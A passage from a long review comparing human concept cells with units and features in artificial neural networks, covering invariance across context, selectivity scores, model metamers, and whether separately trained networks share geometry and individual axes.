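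Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred person. A typical cell's firing rate rose from about five spikes per second to about 25 for the television host Diego Topa in either story. Both stories used the same photograph, but this probably doesn't explain the similar responses. When the patients retold the stories, they named the person without seeing a picture, and none of the 22 units that the researchers could test responded differently between the stories.

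Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which responses pass only if any difference between them is demonstrably small. The responses passed in at least 95% of the cases with no significant difference. A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person in 84% of trials and the story in 46%, with chance at 50% for each.

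Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, used a different kind of context, a question such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". After seeing the question, the patient saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted it better. Each session had five questions and four pictures, selected because they evoked responses. Of 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, 597 fired differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. Only 50 were conjunctive, meaning that their response to a picture depended on which question came before it, though chance would have produced about three. One of these neurons fired only when a picture of a train followed a question about brightness.

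Most cells that responded to a particular thing did so regardless of context, but the share of exceptions differed between studies. Of the 597 neurons that distinguished the pictures, 73 (12%) also varied with the question, including 37 of the 174 (21%) in the hippocampus. With the stories, the figure was one in 33. One neuron responded only to a hamburger, but it responded more strongly when the patient was asked when they had last seen one.

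Part of the gap may exist because Bausch's team could detect smaller effects. It showed each picture about 30 times with each question, two to three times as many presentations as the story experiment had for each story. The questions also changed what the patient had to do with the picture, which the stories did not. And each thing was shown in only one picture, so the neurons that responded to it may not have been concept cells. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) followed the same neurons from a picture-memory task to a navigation task and concluded that neurons can change what they represent. So a neuron that responds the same way across stories may not do so across tasks.

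Representing things and contexts with separate cells requires fewer cells than representing each combination with its own. Four pictures and five questions make 20 combinations, which would take 20 conjunctive cells but only nine separate ones. Separate cells also allow generalization across contexts. Bausch and colleagues trained a decoder to recognize a picture under some questions, and it did just as well under others. The drawback is that when cells for several things and contexts are active at once, their activity doesn't indicate which thing belongs with which context.

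The same recordings contain a possible solution. During the experiment, picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex began to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. This sequence was absent before the experiment and still present afterwards, as one would expect if the connections between the neurons had strengthened. The finding is based on 40 pairs of neurons from six sessions, and was significant in only three of those sessions.

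### Features shared between languages and media

Artificial networks have features that pass several of these tests. In the best-known early example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and for photographs of the bridge.

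In one respect, this feature is closer to a concept cell than CLIP's units are. It responds to two kinds of input, because Claude receives text as tokens, whereas CLIP's image network receives even words as pixels. The researchers also trained the autoencoder only on text, so its dictionary couldn't have been fitted to photographs, and the model itself must use a similar direction for text and photographs. But they picked the feature out of millions because it was striking, so we can't infer from it how common such features are.

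In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features that represented the language of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms instead, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language, so the shared features helped produce the answer.

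They also compared whole paragraphs with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features were active in English and 60 in French, and 40 were active in both, the overlap would be 40 out of 80, or 50%. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output, where the model processes particular words. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

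In the bilingual hippocampus, single neurons responded differently to the two languages and only the geometry matched. In Claude, many of the individual features match too. But the comparison is uneven, because researchers extracted Claude's features from the whole population with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, and hippocampal recordings are too small for that. With enough neurons, researchers might find shared directions in the hippocampus as well, since the population has the same geometry in both languages.

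Features shared between pictures and text are less common than the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the final vectors of CLIP and three similar models. Most features were active mainly for images or mainly for text, even though training had pushed the vectors of matching images and captions together. They also found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that pointed in similar directions and were active for matching images and captions. In such a model, a picture of a bridge and the word "bridge" may activate two related features instead of a single shared one.

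That agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a small share of units in LLaVA 1.5 respond to both media. It also loosely parallels the MTL, where most cells that respond to a picture don't respond to the name. The shares can't be compared, since patients are shown the names of things the cell is already known to prefer, while researchers working on networks include every unit or feature.

### Is there a stable feature under a changing word?

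Language models seem to lack the invariance of concept cells in the human MTL. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each token's activation vector incorporates information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bank" is therefore different after "river" than after "savings", and even the vector for an unambiguous name changes from one sentence to the next.

The vector for a word can change with context while a feature within it stays the same. Suppose the vector for "bridge" is 5 times a bridge direction plus 2 times a fog direction in one text, and 5 times the bridge direction plus 3 times a traffic direction in another. If the three directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the two vectors are √13, or about 3.6, apart, but the bridge feature has a strength of 5 in both. Bausch's team found that this arrangement was the most common in people, with neurons in place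 of directions.

Some evidence suggests that models have such features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active in many kinds of text. The entity cells of Yona and colleagues were also consistent across phrases, but the researchers had selected the cells partly for this consistency, so we can't tell from them how typical it is.

A fairer test would copy the human experiment by combining a set of names with a set of questions and counting the features that depend on the name, on the question, on both, or on a particular combination. The question would have to come before the name. In most language models a token can't receive information from later tokens, so a name at the start of a prompt has the same vector whatever follows, and would look perfectly invariant simply because of its position. The result could also depend on the size of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A large dictionary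 might have one entry for the bridge in travel writing and another for the bridge in engineering reports, so an apparent conjunctive code could be a product of the autoencoder.

### Inputs that only the network finds equivalent

All the tests so far check for too little invariance, such as a unit that responds to grandmother's face but not to her name. A network can also have too much invariance and respond the same way to inputs that people find completely different. Ordinary photographs and sentences are unlikely to reveal this.

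Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such inputs in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart, a term from colour vision, where different mixtures of light can look identical. The researchers recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same activations at that stage, and checked that the network still assigned it to the same category. They then asked people to sort the new images into 16 categories. They did the same with sounds and networks for hearing.

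People could usually recognize the result when the researchers had matched an early stage, but often couldn't recognize it at all when they had matched a late one, even though the network responded to it as it did to the original elephant. This held for networks trained with and without labels. Changes to the training made the metamers easier to recognize but didn't close the gap between people and networks.

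A network can agree with people on nearly every photograph and still respond very differently to other images. If one system recognized dogs only by their fur and another only by their outline, they would give the same answers on most photographs, because photographs of dogs nearly always contain both. They would disagree on an image full of fur with no outline. Natural images are a tiny and very regular part of all possible images, and many different rules give the same answers on them. Agreement on natural images therefore shows that two systems respond alike to what they usually encounter, but not that they respond for the same reasons.

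The metamers also cast doubt on the similarity between networks. Networks often failed to recognize metamers made from other networks, and the ones they did recognize tended to be those that people could recognize. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own beyond those its task requires. They also found that a network's score on standard comparisons with brain activity did not predict how recognizable its metamers were. This weakens any inference from a good match on natural images, such as the one between multimodal networks and the hippocampus.

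In a sense, single concept cells also have metamers. One neuron's responses to the three photographs of Charlotte Caniggia were indistinguishable, but the patient could still tell the photographs apart because other parts of the brain keep the details that the cell discards. Feather and colleagues matched the activity of a whole stage of the network, leaving later stages almost no information to distinguish the images. The closest equivalent in a person would be two stimuli that the entire visual system confuses, which is why the researchers compared the networks with what people could recognize rather than with the firing of single cells.

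Brains and networks both have some units or features that respond to one thing across photographs and words, so in that limited sense they share invariance to view and medium. These networks have nothing to compare with the brain's responses to smell. Invariance to language is better established for features in language models than for single cells in people, where the evidence is mostly about geometry. Invariance to context is better established for human neurons, which researchers have tested in controlled experiments, than for language models, where the evidence is mainly examples. It is unknown whether concept cells also respond to inputs that no person would recognize, because the recordings have used only pictures, words, sounds and smells that meant something to the patient.

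## Selectivity: one concept, related concepts or a region of feature space

A neuron can respond to every photograph of Jennifer Aniston, and to her name, and still respond to a hundred other people. Those other responses determine how selective it is. Researchers can test invariance by showing more pictures of Aniston, but selectivity is harder to establish because a full test would require showing everything other than Aniston.

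### Three scores for one cell

The 2005 study scored its units by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random picture of the preferred person evokes more spikes than a random picture of something else. Research on artificial networks often uses two other measures, which Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared on the same units. Precision is the share of stimuli above some threshold that belong to the preferred class. Researchers may take the 60 images that activate a unit most, so a unit with 50 lamps among its top 60 has a precision of 0.83. The class-selectivity index compares two averages:

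(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for images of the preferred class and μ₂ its mean for all other images. The index is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the unit is silent for everything else.

Take an invented cell in someone who knows 20,000 concepts. It fires five spikes for a picture of one particular friend, five spikes for 0.5% of everything else, and none for the rest. A false positive rate of 0.5% sounds tiny, but it amounts to about 100 other concepts. If the person sees one picture of each concept, the cell gets these scores:

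- ROC area: 0.9975. The friend's picture beats 99.5% of the others and ties with the rest, and ties count half.
- Class-selectivity index: 0.99. The average for everything else is only 0.025 spikes.
- Precision: 0.01. Only one of the 101 pictures that evoke a response shows the friend.

The ROC area and the index average over all items outside the concept, so 100 responses to those items barely affect either measure when nearly 20,000 others produce no response. Precision instead compares those 100 responses with the correct ones.

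Patients don't have time to view 20,000 pictures. If the session includes pictures of 100 random other concepts, the cell has a 61% chance of not responding to any of them, and it would then score perfectly on all three measures. Such a cell is plausible, since the estimate by Waydo and colleagues implies that a typical neuron responds to 50 to 150 concepts.

### The butterfly unit

Researchers can test an artificial unit on far more images than they can show a neuron. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, had correctly sorted into 1,000 categories. Of the 2,239 units they examined in its last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class-selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit responded more strongly to every image of one category than to any image outside it. The unit that came closest did so for only 8% of the Monarch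 butterfly images.

A unit one layer earlier shows why the scores differ so much. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it counts as a Monarch detector by an earlier study's cutoff of 75%. But the test included 1,241 Monarch images, and the other 1,182 activated the unit less, including 72 that didn't activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness (the hit rate minus the false positive rate), which was 0.82 for this unit. But only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a modest false positive rate meant that nearly all the images above the threshold showed something else. They conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories.

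The butterfly unit would have scored higher on the measure used for patients, the area under the ROC curve. Its informedness of 0.82 guarantees an area of at least 0.82, and at least 0.91 if the curve bulges upward, as it usually does. Both figures are within the range of the invariant units in the 2005 study, so the butterfly unit could have been counted among them. It is unknown how the human cells would score if tested on 720,000 photographs.

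The measures can even give different preferred categories for the same unit. People saw dogs in images generated to activate one AlexNet unit. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was computer monitors.

### Does a network need selective units?

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues switched off units in image classifiers and found that those with a high class-selectivity index were not especially important to performance. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos followed this up in 2020 by changing how selective units became during training. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, concludes from this line of work that single-unit selectivity matters far less than its prominence in neuroscience suggests, and that strong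 selectivity can even accompany worse performance. Lindsay attributes the emphasis on it to a time when researchers could record only one neuron at a time.

Another ablation study from 2018, which Gale and colleagues cite, found that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching category more than of others. The two results are compatible because, in a network with 1,000 equally common categories, losing Monarchs altogether would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Morcos and colleagues had also picked their selective units by an index on which two-thirds of the units in AlexNet's last hidden layer pass a threshold of 0.9. Single units can also matter a great deal for one subject in language models. Yona and colleagues more recently found that disrupting certain units removed facts about Barack Obama but barely affected facts about Donald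 Trump.

The training experiments still show that a network can perform well without selective units. The rotated network in the two-unit example did so because it kept its grandmother and bridge directions, although neither unit responded mainly to one thing.

The nearest equivalent for brains is to leave neurons out of a decoder. In the marmoset recordings, removing the identity-selective neurons made little difference to decoding. But in recordings of people looking at objects, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* that category-selective neurons accounted for most of the decoder's success. Neither result shows which neurons the rest of the brain relies on.

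### Discrete concepts or tuning curves

If a concept cell stands for a discrete concept, it responds fully to that concept and not at all to others close in meaning. A plot of its response against distance in meaning would look like a box. A graded cell would have a tuning curve instead, with a peak at the preferred concept and weaker responses to related ones. (Neuroscientists borrowed the term from vision, where a cell that prefers vertical lines fires less and less as the line tilts.)

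The discrete account fits units that respond to only one picture, such as the 314 in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. But the choice of pictures can produce this result. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes for a cat, seven for a lynx, four for a dog and none for a bridge or an actress. If the session includes only the cat, the bridge and the actress, the cell seems to respond to a single concept. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (2023) makes this objection to earlier studies, whose mixed picture sets were designed to find as many responsive units as possible. A high response threshold has a similar effect, because the four spikes for the dog may not count as a response.

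In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. Of 4,917 units, 785 responded to at least one picture. Of the responsive units in the hippocampus, 57% responded to only one picture, even though the set contained nine others from the same category, which is good evidence for narrow tuning. Units that responded to several pictures often responded to members of one category.

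The researchers then combined the firing of all the units in a region into one vector per picture and grouped the pictures by the similarity of these vectors. This recovered the ten categories almost perfectly in the amygdala and hippocampus, though in the amygdala one computer was grouped with the musical instruments. Units that had not passed any response test still carried some of this structure. A decoder trained to identify individual pictures confused two birds, for example, more often than a bird and a chair. Reber and colleagues suggest that this overlap in the firing for related pictures helps people generalize at the expense of detail, and may contribute to false memories. The decoder made these errors, not the patients, who only had to say whether each object was natural or man-made and did so with about 98% accuracy.

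Similar population vectors don't prove that single cells respond in a graded way. If one cell responds in an all-or-none way to sparrows and owls, and another to owls and ducks, the vectors for birds will resemble one another even though neither cell has a tuning curve.

Karkowski, Kehl and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tested single cells more directly. They analyzed spikes in real time, and when a picture evoked a response, they chose the next stimuli by their closeness in meaning to that picture. Concept cells gave graded responses, with the steepest tuning curves in the hippocampus, so the discrete account comes closest to being right there. Models that place each thing at a point in a continuous space of meaning predicted the activity of the whole population better than models based on categories or networks.

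A smooth curve of average responses can come from a cell that responds in an all-or-none way on each trial. If a cell fires ten spikes on every trial with a cat, but ten on half the trials with a lynx and none on the other half, its average for the lynx is five. Researchers can distinguish this cell from one that reliably fires five spikes by looking at the counts on individual trials.

Graded tuning is compatible with the invariance that Rey and colleagues found in 2020, when most cells' spike counts didn't reveal which photograph of a person the patient was seeing. In its simplest form, the graded account says:

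response = *f*(*d*)

where *d* is the distance in meaning between the thing shown and the cell's preferred thing, and *f* falls as *d* grows. Every photograph of Aniston shows the same person, so *d* is zero each time and the response stays the same. A colleague of hers lies at some distance and evokes a weaker response, which is again the same for every photograph of that colleague. The cell is invariant within each concept and graded between them.

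### A region of visual features

Some of these cells may respond to how things look rather than what they mean. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, showed 12 patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that fired often enough to analyze, 155 distinguished between people. Fifty-three of these responded to one celebrity and 102 to more than one, about 2.5 on average.

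To find out what those several people had in common, the researchers passed the photographs through a face-recognition network and arranged them on a two-dimensional map by the similarity of their activations, without regard to fame or friendships. They then marked the parts of the map where the photographs made each neuron fire most and compared the result with 1,000 shuffled versions. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred celebrities lay within a single region, where faces shared features such as skin tone and eye shape.

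The criteria were loose. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass the first statistical test by chance, and noise tends to push about one of the 50 celebrities above the second cutoff. Tests with new faces therefore matter more. For 26 neurons, the region also contained faces of strangers from another set of photographs, and the neurons fired slightly more for these faces than for those of strangers outside the region. The patients had never seen these strangers, so they could hardly have had concepts of them.

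The object study applied the same method to pictures of 50 kinds of object. Its four experiments covered 3,173 neurons. In the main experiment, 89 of 874 neurons each responded to a region of the map, which typically contained about five kinds of object. One photograph labelled "apple" showed a room with apples in it and was among the chairs on the map. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph, so its response matched the picture's appearance rather than its label.

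Cao and colleagues distinguish this region code from the axis code of the macaque inferotemporal cortex, where a cell's firing increases as a stimulus moves along a particular direction in feature space. In the object study, 3.2% of neurons fitted an axis code, fewer than expected by chance.

The accounts make different predictions for a cell whose preferred stimulus is Jennifer Aniston:

| Stimulus | Discrete concept | Graded meaning | Region of visual features |
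|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of her | Full response | Full response | Strong response if she looks similar in it |
| Her written name | Response | Response | No response |
| A stranger who resembles her | No response | Weak or no response | Strong response |
| A co-star who looks different | No response | Partial response | No response |

A region of visual features can't explain cells that meet the strict definition of a concept cell, because a written name looks nothing like a face. But a response to an unfamiliar face is hard to explain by meaning. Both kinds of cell may exist, possibly as successive stages. In the face study, neurons whose preferred people looked alike began to respond at about 264 milliseconds, those whose preferred people were conceptually related at 387, and those with a single preferred person at 438.

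Appearance and meaning are hard to separate because things that are close in meaning often look alike. Five patients rated every pair of celebrities for similarity in appearance and in meaning, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. A cell that responds to visual features could therefore appear to have a tuning curve over meaning. Reber and colleagues checked that simple measures of image similarity didn't reproduce their categories, but those measures compare images at a low level and would miss a shared shape in different positions. Testing the tuning curves with written words would be more decisive.

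### Words in a story

These experiments present one picture at a time, whereas Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. They report in their abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that the selectivities of individual neurons "span multiple unrelated semantic categories", while the distance between population responses to two words correlates with how far apart the words are in meaning. In a talk about the study, Franch (2025) said that context-sensitive language models matched the neural patterns better than Word2Vec, which gives a word the same vector in every context. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", evoked a wider range of responses. Sometimes two words with very similar meanings had more distinct patterns than expected, perhaps to keep them from being confused.

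*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports on 498 neurons from 15 patients who heard 47 minutes of podcasts. The researchers found 13 groups of words that drove the neurons in similar ways. The words were closer in meaning than chance would predict in only one group, about as close as random words in eight, and further apart in four. Individual neurons also changed their preferences from one story to the next, but the arrangement of words across the population was partly preserved.

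This seems to contradict the finding that concept cells responded the same way in two stories about Jackie Chan. Yan and Hayden suggest that the two kinds of response lie on a continuum, and that isolated pictures favour dedicated neurons while rapid speech favours mixed ones. But their comparison used simulated concept cells, not recorded ones. Their maps of single neurons' preferences covered 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard, so the maps show a fitted model's predictions.

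The speed of speech also makes selective responses hard to see. The podcasts averaged one word every 0.38 seconds, and a concept cell takes about 0.3 seconds to respond to a picture and longer to respond to a name. A response to one word would often overlap with the next. A convincing test would first use pictures to find a patient's concept cells, then play that patient a story that mentions the people those cells respond to.

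### Aniston and her co-star

According to Kubska and Kamiński, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. An artificial unit is called polysemantic if it responds to two things that seem unrelated, like the cat faces and car fronts that activate a unit in InceptionV1. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity together as a topic that neuroscience and AI interpretability share. But a unit can respond to two things for at least three different reasons.

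Poor spike sorting could have merged the neighbouring Aniston and Kobe Bryant neurons into one unit, which would then seem to respond to both people. Cao and colleagues found that units with several preferred categories were as well isolated as units with one, so this error probably doesn't explain most of their multi-category units.

Association may also explain why a neuron responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who appeared together for years. In another case, a neuron that responded to a patient's relative came to respond to the Eiffel Tower too, once the patient had associated the two.

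The third is superposition, which predicts nearly the opposite. Features that share units interfere when they are active together, so a network that has to save space should combine things that rarely occur together. It would do better to combine Aniston with some kind of pump than with Kudrow. On this reasoning, the Aniston cell's response to Kudrow is a different phenomenon from the cat-and-car unit, and is more like CLIP's unit for *Friends* or the Trump unit's weaker response to Mike Pence.

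The podcast results fit superposition better, since some groups of neurons preferred words that were unusually far apart in meaning. The face study may contain examples of both. Of the 62 neurons that preferred several people, the researchers classified 16 by visual similarity alone, 6 by conceptual association alone, 21 by both and 19 by neither. Those last 19 may be polysemantic in the AI sense, though a patient may connect two celebrities for reasons the ratings don't capture.

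Selectivity in brains and networks is therefore only loosely similar. Both have some units with strong preferences and many with mixed ones, but most of the best-studied network units prefer a category or a topic, while the best-known human cells prefer an individual. No one has shown that any unit in the human MTL or a large network responds to only one concept.

Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to recall series of words. Gale and colleagues report that some units became perfectly selective for one letter or word when the network had to hold several words at once, but none did in networks trained on one word at a time. AlexNet likewise handles one image at a time, while a person remembering a meeting has to keep a friend, a café and a conversation apart. The need to remember several things at once might explain why hippocampal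 cells are more selective than AlexNet's units. But the recurrent networks were tiny, and their size could explain their selective units instead.

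## Whether separately trained networks share geometry and individual units

Two networks can both have sparse, selective units that respond to different things, such as dogs and cars in one network and textures and road signs in the other. Researchers have tested whether networks also represent the same things by comparing the distances between inputs in each network (shared geometry) and the responses of individual units (shared axes).

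### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about shared geometry. It proposes that as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, they converge on the same representation, even if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, networks converge on a statistical model of the reality that produces them.

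Huh and colleagues measure alignment by counting shared neighbours. For each of, say, 1,000 photographs, they list the ten others whose activation vectors are closest to it in each network. If the two lists share four photographs, the score for that photograph is 0.4. The alignment score is the average over all the photographs. It is 1 if the two lists always contain the same photographs, and about 0.01 if the lists are unrelated.

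"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured how similarly 78 vision models represent images and tested them on 19 image tasks. The models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and among themselves. However, 60 of the 78 were trained ResNets, an older design, and many of these had learned from artificial images. Another 17 were vision transformers. If the transformers were mostly among the strong models, their common design could explain part of the similarity.

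Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with the vision models. The highest alignment score was only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average, though this is about 16 times the chance level. The researchers leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

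Comparing many pairs of layers and keeping the highest score may also have raised the larger models' scores, because a model with more layers has more chances to score high by luck.

The choice of measure matters even more. The researchers first used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. They argue that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis. The evidence that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together is much stronger than the evidence that they agree on the similarities between all inputs.

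Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that two models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. For example, any caption leaves out some of what a photograph of a solar eclipse shows, and a belief in free speech can't be conveyed by a photograph. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the alignment between language and vision models.

Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating cross-modal convergence with single-stimulus, intra-modal dispersion*, re-tested the hypothesis image by image. They rotated the activation spaces of four large vision transformers to match the positions of the 1,024 Wikipedia images as closely as possible, then measured how much each image's position still differed between models. Alignment with language models was up to twice as high on the images whose positions differed least as on those whose positions differed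 most. Leaving out the quarter of images that differed most raised alignment for every pair of vision and language models, and leaving out the quarter that differed least lowered it.

So an average score like 0.16 does not show how much agreement differs between images. Hosseini and colleagues do not yet know what the high-agreement images have in common. Their choice of models may explain part of the effect, since two of the four were versions of CLIP, which learns from captions. Choosing images on which all four agree could favour those that the other two models happen to represent as a language-trained model would.

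### What a rotation hides

These results don't bear directly on concept cells, which are single neurons, because the alignment score depends only on how close the inputs lie to one another. In the earlier two-unit example, the rotation removes the grandmother unit but leaves every input with the same neighbours. The original and rotated networks therefore have a perfect alignment score of 1, even though only the original has a grandmother unit. A high score therefore can't be evidence that networks share such units.

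In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) show the same problem in a real network. The first layer of AlexNet has 64 filters, many of which detect edges at particular angles. After a random rotation, hardly any of them look like edge detectors, yet CKA and several other popular measures score the original and rotated sets as identical.

Linear regression, the usual method for comparing networks with brains, is even more permissive. It predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, so the prediction can be accurate even if no single unit resembles the neuron.

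### Units that recur

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues trained four copies of an AlexNet-style classifier from different random starting weights and paired units whose activations were correlated. Some units had close counterparts in the other networks and some had none. Often a small group of units in one network covered the same subspace as a group in another but used different axes, so the groups shared features even though their individual units did not match.

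In 2023, Dravid and colleagues compared eight vision models, including classifiers, models trained without labels and image generators. They found units that were active in the same parts of the same images across models, and named them Rosetta neurons. Huh and colleagues cite Rosetta neurons as evidence that models converge at the level of single units.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) did a similar search in language models. They took GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained from five random starting points and correlated the activations of their feed-forward units over 100 million tokens. Although the networks had the same design and training data, only 1% to 5% of the units were universal, meaning that they consistently had a counterpart in the other networks that was active on the same inputs.

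Each search shows that some units recur, but the good matches reveal little about the rest of the layer. Large layers also contain so many units that even one with no true counterpart will have a match that looks somewhat similar.

### The rotation test

The rotation test asks whether the units of two networks match better than arbitrary directions would. It takes three steps:

1. Show both networks the same inputs, pair up their units by the correlation of their responses, and average the correlations.
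2. Rotate one network's activation space at random. This keeps every distance between inputs but replaces each unit with a mixture of units.
3. Pair up the units again and compare the averages.

If the axes are arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference. If the networks share axes, the match should get worse.

Suppose two networks each have the same two units, which vary equally and independently. Each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart, so the score is 1. Rotating one network's activations by 45 degrees makes each of its axes an equal mixture of both units, which lowers the best correlation to 0.71. With 768 such units instead of two, a random rotation would lower it to about 0.12.

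Pairing units is harder when the networks differ in size. One simple rule pairs each unit with its best match in the other network, even if several units share the same match. Khosla and Williams illustrate the flaw in this rule with two networks of three units each that have nothing in common, and a third network of six units that matches both. The rule rates each small network as perfectly similar to the large one, because every unit in the small network has a match there. Their soft matching method instead gives every unit within a network the same total weight and lets a unit divide its weight among several matches. Each small network then scores 0.5 against the large one.

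The test compared image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images. In every comparison, for both early and late layers, the match got steadily worse as the rotation increased. The units matched better than arbitrary directions did, though they were far from identical.

Soft matching can also distinguish between models that regression cannot. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from four people who had each viewed 1,000 images. Linear regression gave similar rankings for every combination of model and brain region. Under soft matching, convolutional networks fitted the ventral visual stream, the pathway involved in recognizing objects, better than transformers did. By the same measure, all four classifiers fitted this pathway better than the two other visual pathways tested.

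In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more networks and several kinds of brain data. They published the full study in 2026. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider whether such axes in the brain reflect the biological importance of faces, places and food. These categories have no biological importance for an image classifier, so matching axes in networks would need another explanation.

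Different people seem to share some axes in the sensory areas, but nothing suggests that one patient's Jennifer Aniston neuron in the medial temporal lobe (MTL) has a particular counterpart in another patient.

### Twelve language models

Language models are a harder case because many researchers assume that their features lie along directions unrelated to single units. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation test to 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba. All are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters. Mamba isn't a transformer, so it helps test whether the result depends on architecture.

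They examined the residual stream, a running vector that each block of the model takes as input and adds to. No function like ReLU acts on its units one at a time, so there is less reason to expect individual units to be meaningful here than in the feed-forward layers that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

The models read 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, de Varda and colleagues used 60% of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in the other model. They then measured the correlation on sentences they had set aside, so lucky matches couldn't inflate the score. They used the rule that lets units share a partner, but its bias towards large networks matters little here because a rotation doesn't change the number of units.

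They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. The average correlation fell from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop, 0.021 before rounding, was small but appeared in all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing a design therefore made the models more alike overall, but did not noticeably increase how much their similarity depended on the original axes.

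More than nine-tenths of the match remained after the rotation. Very little would have remained if the units had been independent. The match probably persisted because many units in a language model vary together, so almost any direction reflects the same broad differences between sentences. De Varda and colleagues describe an extreme case in the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all units follow one shared direction.

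They also matched the models' units to fMRI voxels in the language areas of people who had read the same sentences (384 sentences in one experiment and 243 in another). The main analysis used the 20% of voxels with the most reliable responses. The researchers also searched for the rotation of a model's axes that best fit the voxels and tested it on new sentences.

| Units matched to | Random rotation | Original axes | Best rotation found |
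|---|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 | higher for all 12 models |
| Reliable voxels, 384 sentences | 0.054 | 0.065 | higher for all 12 models |
| Reliable voxels, 243 sentences | 0.052 | 0.071 | higher for all 12 models |
| All language voxels, 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| All language voxels, 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

For the reliable voxels, rotation lowered the match by about 17% in the larger experiment and 27% in the smaller one. The correlations are tiny partly because the scans are noisy. Even the reliable voxels' responses to the same sentences had a correlation of only about 0.09 to 0.13 between sessions.

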